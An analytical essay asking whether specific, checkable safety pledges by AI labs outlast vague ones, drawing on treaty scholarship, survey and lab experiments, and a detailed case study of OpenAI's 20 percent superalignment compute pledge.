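# Do specific, checkable pledges by AI labs last longer than vague ones?

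## What the labs promised, and what counts as keeping a promise

Companies that build advanced AI systems have made many public promises about how they will build them. Some are broad, such as a promise that the technology will benefit everyone, and others include a percentage or a date. Most are voluntary, so the company that wrote a promise can usually rewrite it.

A *pledge* here is any public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whether or not a law enforces it. The *erosion prediction* is that companies drop their specific, checkable pledges first, because those constrain them most. The opposing *visibility prediction* is that these pledges last, because outsiders see when a company breaks one and its reputation suffers.

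Testing the predictions requires careful definitions, because a promise can be specific without being checkable, and it can stay on a web page long after the company has stopped acting on it.

### The companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. It has since restructured into a for-profit company, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

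Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats public commitments as a large part of the company's strategy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers.

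Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes the Gemini models. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Because the lab is part of Google, some of the promises that apply to its work are Google's.

### What they promise

The broadest promises are *mission statements*, which say what an organisation is for without specifying an act, amount or date. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a page of principles, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* added a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control. It is hard to think of a product launch that would clearly break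 either promise.

Other promises concern resources. In the best-known of these, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to superalignment, its name for research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models.

*Exclusions* are promises not to build something. In June 2018, after months of internal argument over Project Maven, in which the US military used Google's technology to analyse drone footage, Google listed four kinds of AI application it would not pursue. They included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google called its new principles "concrete standards", while an article published the same day was headlined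 *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Both descriptions are partly right. The weapons line identifies a recognisable kind of product. But under the line about technologies likely to cause "overall harm", Google can proceed wherever it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, so it has promised only to weigh the two.

OpenAI made a statement of the same form in its November 2026 post. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI would leave superintelligence unbuilt if building it meant that people gave up control of their future. It is unclear what would count as giving up control.

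A *conditional pledge* commits a lab to act in a certain way if a stated condition is met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the scaling of its models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A later version (Anthropic, 2025) described the whole document as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless" safeguards were in place. OpenAI's Charter contains a more unusual conditional pledge to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

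Finally there are *dated deliverables*. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic has since archived the goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A deliverable can also be tied to an event instead of a date. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each level, and the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third.

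A goal like the jailbreak one still counts as a pledge under the definition, because Anthropic wrote that it "will" do the thing. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does describe the company's roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which it will grade openly. That disclaimer concerns how firmly the company binds itself, which is easy to confuse with how specific the pledge is. Anthropic can set an exact date without firmly committing to meet it. Readers have confused the two before. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments, though it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

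### Specificity and verifiability

A pledge's *specificity* is the degree to which its wording determines what would count as keeping it. This depends on how clearly the pledge states who will do what, how much of it, and by when.

A pledge that Anthropic made on 30 November 2026 does well on all of them. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will not use any new model "that advances the frontier" for research on upcoming models during the first 14 days after training it. The act is keeping the model off that research, the amount is 14 days, the clock starts when training ends, and the responsible party is Anthropic. People could still disagree about which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at their successors, but they would at least know what facts to look for when judging whether Anthropic had kept the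 pledge.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is much harder to check, even though it includes numbers, because a number makes a pledge checkable only if people can work out what it measures. The typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter gives no method for estimating that chance and no test of who is value-aligned, and it leaves the form of the assistance to "case-by-case agreements". The 20 percent pledge had a similar gap, since a person familiar with the superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that there were never clear metrics for calculating the share.

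The question of who made the promise tends to get the least attention. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a table with two columns of safety measures. One lists the company's own plans, and the other lists recommendations for the whole industry, in sentences that begin "A frontier developer should". Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Some of them are fairly demanding, but nobody has promised to carry them out.

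A pledge can also be specific without being ambitious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the same essay in which he announced Anthropic's 14-day period. The two periods are equally specific, but the shorter one is easier to keep.

*Verifiability* is how far people outside the company can find out whether it kept a pledge. We judge it by asking who could find out, and from what information.

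Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them. Anyone can see online whether a report has appeared, but its accuracy is much harder to judge. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, says the reports help transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, raise the same difficulty. OpenAI has decided to publish them over time. But they come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them, according to a report relayed in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

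To check whether a company kept a pledge about its internal conduct, outsiders need access or a leak. Fortune's account of the 20 percent pledge relies on about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. Access has grown recently. In September 2026 Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), an arrangement Amodei describes as "employee-like". In October the company agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's 2026 policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic carried out a risk assessment but not that the assessment was any good.

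A pledge can therefore become easier or harder to check without any change in its wording. Evaluators with employee-like access might well be able to tell whether a new model spent its first two weeks on AI research, but newspaper readers could not.

Crossing the two properties gives four combinations.

| | Public material is enough to check it | Checking it takes access to the company |
|---|---|---|
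| **Specific** | Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on its successors |
| **Vague** | Google: "responsibly share AI knowledge" | OpenAI: "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" |

Google's promise to share knowledge is an unusual case. Anyone can check what the company publishes, but the promise doesn't specify how much it must share. Both predictions treat "specific" and "checkable" as a pair, so pledges with only one of these properties are useful for finding out which one matters.

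### Two meanings of "kept"

If a company's five-year-old promise is still on its website, in one sense the company has only left the text up, which is different from keeping the promise.

A pledge is *kept in conduct* if the company did what the pledge said. *Survival of the text* means that the wording still stands, whatever the company does. The two come apart in both directions. A company can leave a pledge on its website and ignore it. It can also take a pledge down because it has finished the job: Anthropic reported that it had met its jailbreak-finding goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed the goal from its roadmap on 19 October. Someone who tracked only the wording would have recorded a disappearance. (The judgement that it met the goal is Anthropic's own.)

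Vague statements can be tested for survival but not for conduct. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the sentence doesn't specify any act or omission that would count as failing to do so, so we can't check whether OpenAI has kept it in conduct. The sentence does pass the test of survival. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the mission in its tax filings down to little more than that one line. Anyone who counts surviving sentences will therefore probably find that vague ones do well, but will learn very little about how the companies behaved.

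A pledge can also survive in part. Gioino counts six changes in nine years to what OpenAI kept calling its mission, and whether the statement survived depends on how much of the original wording has to remain.

Five outcomes cover most of what can happen to a pledge. It is *kept* if the company did what it promised, on the terms it promised. It is *missed* if the date or trigger came while the wording was still in force and the company did not do what it promised. It is *reinterpreted* if the company changes what the pledge requires, by rereading or rewriting it, but still treats it as the same pledge. It is *withdrawn* if the company drops it without fulfilling it. It is *not yet due* if the date or trigger has not yet come.

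One pledge can receive several of these labels. Anthropic's first policy called for tests of its models every three months. Its log of policy changes still includes an admission from October 2024 that the latest round had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic responded with a new policy that clarified an "ambiguous" definition of the interval and lengthened it to six months. This counts as a miss followed by a reinterpretation. Anthropic's reason for the change was that rushing makes tests worse, which may well be right, and a three-day delay is trivial. The labels describe what happened to the promise and leave open whether the company was wrong. The case also illustrates low verifiability, since the public account of the delay comes from Anthropic itself.

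Some pledges are too new to judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, due by January 15, 2027.

Conditional pledges are harder to judge, because they stay "not yet due" until their condition is met, and a company can withdraw one before then. OpenAI may have done this with its promise to assist a safer rival. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, but the 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact.

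## Why a precise promise might go first, and why it might last

If OpenAI did drop its promise to assist a safer rival, it did so before anyone could ask it to follow through. That roughly fits the erosion prediction, under which companies should drop promises that threaten to become burdensome. But the visibility prediction could also explain it, because the promise was very hard to check and OpenAI therefore had little to lose by dropping it. A single case can often fit both predictions, so it helps to look at the reasoning behind each before turning to more cases.

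### The argument that precise promises go first

A precise pledge might erode first because its cost is easier to calculate. If a company pledges a stated share of its compute to safety research, its finance department can work out the price, because the same chips could have been training or running products. A pledge to "act responsibly" has no such price, since the company can usually count something it already does.

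The next step in the erosion argument is that a company gives up more to keep a pledge as the stakes rise. Giving up the same share of compute loses it more revenue when chips are scarce and demand for its products is growing. Pausing also hurts a company much more when a three-month delay would lose it the lead than when no rival is close. This step holds only for some pledges, though. Publishing a report every few months takes about the same effort however the race is going, so the erosion argument gives little reason to expect a company to drop that pledge.

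Finally, a company can't make a precise pledge much easier to keep by reinterpreting it, because "20 percent" can't be read as 10 percent. If the pledge becomes too expensive, the company has to break or withdraw it, and people can see that it has done so. With a vague pledge, the company can change what it does and leave the wording alone. After some years of rising costs, we would expect the wording of most vague pledges to still be in place and many of the precise pledges to be gone.

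Legal scholars have studied the same contrast as one between "rules" and "standards". A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on reckless driving is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while what a standard requires is decided only afterwards, when somebody judges what people did.

In domestic law, a court usually decides what a vague commitment means. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade". That wording is hardly more exact than some mission statements, but companies take it seriously because judges interpret it. An AI lab that promises to be responsible mostly judges for itself whether it has kept the promise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes this problem in treaties. It argues that a precise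 rule makes clear what it requires in particular circumstances, which "narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation". Most areas of international relations have no strong courts, so the governments that a vague norm is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

The erosion argument therefore holds only if a lab's pledges are both vague and judged by the lab itself. If an outside body had the authority to interpret vague pledges, the lab could not stretch them so easily.

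A precise promise can constrain less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues note that the United States asked for precise definitions of each crime at the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, because it wanted to give the court less discretion. They add that a sign reading "drive slowly" might slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if most drivers on that road already drive at 50. Similarly, a lab could promise an exact amount of safety testing that is less than it already does.

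Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates the legal form of an agreement from how much change it requires and whether anyone monitors it. Governments can trade these against one another, so a government wary of being bound may still sign a binding agreement if it requires little change or nobody will check compliance. By analogy, the firmest promises from AI labs may often be the easiest to keep. Raustiala leaves precision out of his main scheme, partly because he thinks its importance depends heavily on who reviews compliance.

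### The argument that precise promises last

The visibility argument is that companies keep precise, checkable pledges because they would be caught breaking them. For this to work, outsiders have to notice the breach and know who is responsible, and somebody the company depends on has to care. If a company has promised a report by 1 March and there is no report on 2 March, nobody needs to debate what the promise meant. The company might then lose customers or recruits, or a legislature might stop accepting voluntary promises. The threat of punishment is probably the weakest part of the argument, since many of a lab's customers may never hear about the breach or mind much if they do.

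Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a classic book on bargaining, explains why anyone would want to be bound in this way. A negotiator who publicly stakes their reputation on a position gains an advantage because the other side believes they won't retreat. Schelling noticed that an opponent may undo the commitment by showing that its words have several meanings, since the audience can then no longer tell whether the negotiator has stuck to it. A lab that wants governments or rivals to believe it will pause therefore has a reason to write its pledge clearly.

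However, Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that design features that make a treaty more credible increase compliance by making violations more damaging, so the parties have to weigh better compliance against greater damage if a violation occurs. A lab that suspects it may have to break a pledge has a good reason to leave such features out.

Employees can also use a precise pledge to hold a company to account. A researcher who thinks the safety team is getting too few resources can point to the published number, and a manager then has to address it. If the company has only pledged to benefit humanity, they will probably end up arguing about values. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar effect in law. Once governments accept something as a legal rule, they have to argue about its text, its purpose and the facts, and can no longer appeal purely to interests or power.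 Most AI pledges aren't law, so a manager can still reply that circumstances have changed. But the researcher can resign and talk to a journalist, who will find it much easier to report that the company missed a percentage than that it failed to benefit humanity.

Checking a promise does not always require a third party. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere was quite precise but gave third parties almost no authority. It didn't need to, because other countries could detect the fallout from a test themselves. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect what an AI lab does internally, so precision adds little to a pledge about that conduct unless outsiders have access or somebody leaks information.

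### An example with made-up numbers

A simple example shows how the two arguments fit together. The figures are purely illustrative and come from no study. Suppose a company keeps a pledge whenever keeping it costs less than the company expects to lose by breaking it:

*cost of keeping the pledge < chance of being judged in breach × penalty*

Set the penalty at 20, in whatever units the company uses for money and reputation.

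| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Chance of being judged in breach | Expected penalty | What the company does | If precise pledges cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it (cost still 1) |
| Precise and checkable | 10 | 0.9 | 18 | Keeps it | Breaks it (cost 30) |
| Precise but hidden | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | Breaks it | Breaks it (cost 30) |

The visibility prediction does well at the original costs. The company keeps the precise, checkable pledge even though it costs ten times as much as the vague one. It breaks the hidden pledge, which is equally precise and expensive, because it probably won't be caught.

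For a company to be judged in breach of a pledge, outsiders have to find out what it did and agree that this contradicts the pledge's wording. They rarely find out when the pledge is hard to check, and when it is vague they may know exactly what the company did and still disagree about whether it counts as a breach. The chance of being judged in breach is high only when the pledge is both precise and checkable, so either property alone gives little protection.

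Then triple the cost of the precise pledges. The checkable one now costs 30 and the expected penalty is still 18, so the company breaks it. It would take a penalty of more than 33 to save it. The vague pledge survives because the company can reread it and hold the cost at 1. (If its cost tripled too, to 3, the company would break it as well, since it expects to lose only 2. But nine times out of ten nobody would call this a breach.)

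Both predictions can therefore be right about the same pledge at different times. Visibility protects the pledge until keeping it becomes too burdensome, and then the company gives it up. Fixed exchange rates are a historical example. For about 25 years after the Second World War, governments promised to hold their currencies at stated values, and anyone with a newspaper could check whether they did. They gave the system up in the early 1970s, once holding those values had become too expensive. Abbott and colleagues cite the move to floating rates as a case in which legal commitments weakened over time.

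In practice, the company can also withdraw the pledge openly instead of keeping or breaking it. Suppose the bad publicity from withdrawing amounts to a loss of 8. With the original figures, the company would rather withdraw the checkable pledge (8) than keep it (10) or be caught breaking it (18). It would still quietly break the hidden pledge, at an expected loss of 4. So checkability may lead a company to publicly rewrite promises it would otherwise have ignored. Governments often write the exit into the promise itself. Most arms control agreements let a country leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

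### Experiments on vague language

The example assumes that people punish a clear breach more than a vague one. Political scientists tested this in an online survey experiment with 4,277 American adults, run with the polling company YouGov in summer 2024.

Respondents first gave their party and their view on tax incentives for large companies. Each was then told about an imaginary candidate from their own party, who had made a clear promise that matched their view, a vague statement about growth and jobs, or a statement that pointed both ways. The candidate won his seat and voted on a bill about the incentives. Respondents rated how much they liked him from 0 to 10.

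A candidate who kept a clear promise scored 6.75 on average, and one who broke it scored 4.36. A candidate who cast the same unwelcome vote after a vague statement scored 4.89, so vagueness saved him only about half a point of a roughly 2.4-point fall. It did more to protect his reputation for honesty. Respondents gave the vague candidate 5.03 on whether he was good at keeping promises, compared with 3.98 for the candidate who broke a clear one.

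Everyone in the experiment learned how the candidate had voted, so the researchers could vary how specific the promise was without changing how easily it could be checked. This is almost never possible in real cases. The result suggests that exact wording makes a breach more damaging to the person who made the promise, even when everyone already knows the facts.

Half the respondents also heard an excuse, for instance that large companies had started moving to countries with better tax incentives. The excuse raised the score for breaking a clear promise from 4.36 to 4.81, so it helped the candidate nearly as much as vagueness did. An AI lab can usually offer a similar excuse, that its competitors would not slow down. The comparison is loose because the respondents were voters judging a fictional politician whom they had reason to like, while a lab answers to customers, staff and governments.

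Respondents didn't mark the vague candidate down when he went on to vote as they wanted, so vagueness seemed to do him almost no harm. But before the vote, people who had heard the vague statement were much less sure what he would do. That uncertainty gives someone who only wants to avoid blame little reason to be specific, but it matters a lot to a lab that wants a government to rely on its word.

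Researchers have also studied how speakers behave in laboratory experiments. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) paired students at Tilburg University, one as leader and one as follower, and had them play 21 rounds for money. Each player could contribute to a shared project whose value was low, intermediate or high, and only the leader knew which. The leader decided first whether to contribute and sent a message about the value. The follower saw both the decision and the message before choosing.

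Leaders were tempted to mislead when the value was intermediate. If both players contributed, each earned 90 points, but a follower who held back while the leader contributed earned 100 and left the leader with 30. Leaders therefore wanted followers to believe the value was high, because at a high value followers did best by contributing too.

In one version of the game, leaders had to name a single value. When the true value was intermediate, they lied roughly 72 percent of the time, mostly by calling it high. In another version, they could also name several values or send a blank message. Exact lies fell to roughly 32 percent, and leaders sent a vague or blank message roughly 40 percent of the time. Many people who would have lied seem to prefer saying something vague and true when they have the option.

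Leaders with good news usually said so, so a vague message should have made followers suspicious. When a leader contributed and said the value was "intermediate or high", it was high only 7 percent of the time, though this figure rests on few cases because leaders rarely used the message. More worryingly, followers still contributed in 71 percent of these cases, compared with 87 percent after "high", and the difference was not statistically significant. People who read a lab's promises may well make the same mistake and not ask why the lab chose not to give a number.

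The leaders in this game were describing a fact, not promising to do something. In a companion experiment, Serra-Garcia and colleagues had both players choose at the same time. Informed players often praised the project and then kept their own money. When they had to talk about their own actions, with messages like "I contribute", they contributed significantly more. So a clear statement about what one will do seems to influence behavior somewhat, even without a penalty. This is less certain to hold for companies, where the executive who made the promise may have left by the time it falls due.

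### Gaming, and the possibility that only cost matters

Perhaps the wording of a promise matters much less than the people who carry it out. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, having led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. He knew the rules well because he wrote many of them, but in a resignation essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his Substack, thezvi, he argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that people determined to game a rule will always find a way.

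Exact words can make a promise easier to game, because they show where the obligation stops. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep a new frontier model off research on its successors for 14 days. A lab in a hurry could decide that its new model doesn't "advance the frontier", or call a model finished two weeks early and keep improving it. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends either.) Neither prediction covers this possibility. The text would survive and the company's conduct would literally comply with it, but the promise would have achieved very little.

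The gaming objection is a weaker argument against precision than it first looks. Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which have many exact written procedures and staff who follow them even when it is inconvenient. Mowshowitz himself wants rules and laws alongside culture. If they are right, the same wording should last longer at a lab with a strong safety culture than at one without. This would be difficult to test, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they differ in other ways besides culture.

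A simpler rival explanation is that companies keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones, so neither specificity nor verifiability matters once we know the cost. In the made-up example, the penalty is 20 and the chance of being judged in breach ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so the company keeps any pledge that costs less than 2 and breaks any that costs more than 18. The pledge's wording and visibility matter only between those limits. If the costs of most real pledges fall outside them, cost will explain nearly all of the difference between pledges that last and pledges that don't.

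I don't know of any dataset that would settle this, but there are two reasons to doubt that only the difficulty of keeping a pledge matters, and not its wording. In the survey experiment, people punished the candidate differently for the same vote when only the wording differed. Wording also partly determines how hard a pledge is to keep. The precise pledge in the example is hard to keep because the company can't reinterpret it as something easier. Comparing only pledges that are equally hard to keep would therefore remove one of the main ways specificity affects how long they last.

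### Easy promises and visible failures

Companies choose what to be specific about, and they may be specific only where they already meant to act. If a count showed that they had kept most of their specific pledges, this *selection effect* could explain the result even if the visibility prediction were wrong.

The best-known version of the problem comes from research on treaties. By the mid-1990s several scholars had found that governments generally complied with international agreements despite little enforcement. They concluded that better management, rather than tougher enforcement, would improve cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion. Governments write the treaties they sign, and they often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would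 have done anyway. High compliance with easy treaties is therefore little evidence that governments would comply with demanding ones.

One reply is that compliance is the wrong thing to measure. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* distinguishes compliance (whether a state did what a rule requires) from effectiveness (whether the rule changed what the state did). Downs and colleagues worry about rules with high compliance and low effectiveness, but a rule can also have low compliance and high effectiveness. For example, a lab that would have given 2 percent of its staff time to safety research might promise 10 percent and deliver 6. It would have broken its promise, but the promise would still have tripled the time it spent on safety research.

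I think this reply is right, but it makes the selection problem harder to handle. To judge whether a pledge worked, we need to know what the company would have done without it, and companies rarely tell us.

Some indirect evidence suggests that promisers do select in this way. Real election programmes use vaguer language in countries that are more deeply integrated into the world economy, where governments have less control over whether they can deliver, according to research by the political scientists who ran the survey experiment. Parties seem to become less specific when they can see that a promise might be hard to keep.

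Pledges that unexpectedly became harder to keep are the most informative. A company may make an easy promise in June and find in December that a new competitor has made it hard to keep. If the company keeps it anyway, we can't explain that by saying it chose an easy promise. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute is interesting partly because demand for chips grew so much afterwards.

*Detection bias*, by contrast, makes precise pledges look worse than they are. Abbott and colleagues observe that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. A researcher looking for broken promises will therefore record few failures among vague pledges and many among those with dates and numbers. Anthropic's three-day delay could count as a miss only because its policy specified an interval, whereas nobody could tell when Google was late in sharing AI knowledge.

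On the example's figures, the distortion could be large. If a company broke ten precise, checkable pledges and ten vague ones, outsiders would judge it in breach of about nine of the precise pledges and one of the vague ones. Precise pledges would then look nine times as fragile, even though the company had broken the same number of each. If it also broke ten precise pledges about hidden conduct, outsiders would catch only about two, and those pledges would look far more durable than the checkable ones.

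The two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Correcting for detection bias means also looking closely at what companies did under their vague promises, which takes much more work than checking a date and usually requires help from someone inside the company.

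## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's superalignment pledge is probably the best-known numerical safety pledge by an AI lab. OpenAI worded it so loosely that it could mean several very different amounts of computing power, and on some of those readings the company has until July 2027 to deliver. Both parts of the usual summary, that OpenAI promised one team a fifth of its computing power and that it broke the promise, therefore need qualification.

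### Two wordings in one post

OpenAI announced the pledge on 5 July 2023, together with a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on "vast amounts of compute" to work out how to control much more capable systems. Along the way, it would use AI models to help evaluate other models and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. All of this work needed a lot of compute, so the pledge mattered more to this team than it would have to most safety researchers.

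OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the post, in different words. In the summary at the top, OpenAI said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as if the team would get the compute. Further down, OpenAI described the 20 percent as a share of the compute "we've secured to date over the next four years" and said it would go towards the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment.

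In the longer version, the compute goes to a problem, not a team. The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. Most people read it as describing when OpenAI would hand over the compute, but it could also describe when OpenAI would receive it, since a company can secure chips in 2023 that a supplier will deliver in 2025.

Most early accounts of the pledge left out the words "to date". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire by 2027. Leike himself didn't say which compute he meant when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed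 at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Apart from the number, OpenAI left almost every term of the pledge open.

| Term | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "compute" | Whether to count chips, hours of chip time, money or electricity |
| Base | "secured to date" | Whether chips on order counted as well as chips already running |
| Schedule | "over the next four years" | How much was due in any one year |
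| Recipient | "this effort"; elsewhere, superintelligence alignment with "many teams" | Which teams' work counted |
| Reporting | Nothing | Who would publish the total, and when |

To audit the pledge, someone would need to know how compute is measured, what total the 20 percent applies to, when the compute is due and who receives it. Even then, they couldn't check the pledge without reported figures on how much was delivered.

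One sentence narrows the pledge a little. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and economic disruption. That sentence is about the team's work, not the compute, but it would be strange to announce a special effort, distinguish it from everyday safety work, and then count compute used for the everyday work towards the 20 percent.

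OpenAI also used the post to recruit, ending it with an appeal to machine learning researchers to switch to alignment and links to open positions. It could therefore expect much of the pledge's benefit, in recruits and good publicity, within weeks, while it had given itself four years to provide the compute.

### What the team received

The main evidence that OpenAI fell short is a magazine article, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (May 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

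Kahn's sources said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra chips, which the company called "flex" compute, between budget meetings. They said the superalignment team received far less than a fifth in the regular budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

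OpenAI's pledge illustrates how an open schedule can weaken a promise. The pledge covered four years, but OpenAI allocated chips every three months, so a manager who turned the team down in one quarter could assume there was plenty of time to make it up. The researchers could cite a published number, which should have helped them according to the visibility argument, but the number didn't specify how much compute they were owed that quarter. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team whether it should expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

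The sources for these accounts were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company, but there were several of them and they agreed on the central point. Leike partly backed them up under his own name. After resigning, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His complaint was milder than the one Kahn's sources made, but he was the person best placed to know. A more important limitation is that the sources could have been right about what their own team received without knowing how much compute other teams were using on work that OpenAI might call alignment.

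The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five supported Leike's account and said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work after the reinstatement, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

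Neither the five's account nor the dissenter's looks much like a promise eroding under rising costs. If the five are right, the pledge depended on a single executive, and its wording made little difference once he was gone. If the dissenter is right, OpenAI never kept anything like the pledge as it was popularly understood, so there was no compliance to erode.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

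Sutskever and Leike both left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike in a post that thanked him and set out their approach to safety. They put much more weight on testing the models then in development than on theoretical work on making future models safe. That may be a defensible approach to safety research, but superalignment was largely about future models.

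Disbanding the team didn't by itself break the pledge, since in the longer wording OpenAI had promised compute to the problem rather than to the team. Reassigned researchers could have continued the work elsewhere in the company, but there is some evidence that many did not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. That is one former employee's count, and a smaller group can use a lot of chips. Still, it is hard to see who would have been using a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute on alignment.

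In April 2026, Tech Brew reported a more exact figure. According to a New Yorker investigation it cited, the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier. The old hardware makes the shortfall look worse, because old chips do fewer calculations than the same number of new ones. But Tech Brew's summary doesn't say what the percentage is a share of, which matters a great deal.

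Outsiders might easily never have learned any of this. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company. Those who refused to sign could also lose it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even so, the threat gave employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet about a pledge that nobody could check without their help.

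### OpenAI's reply to the senators

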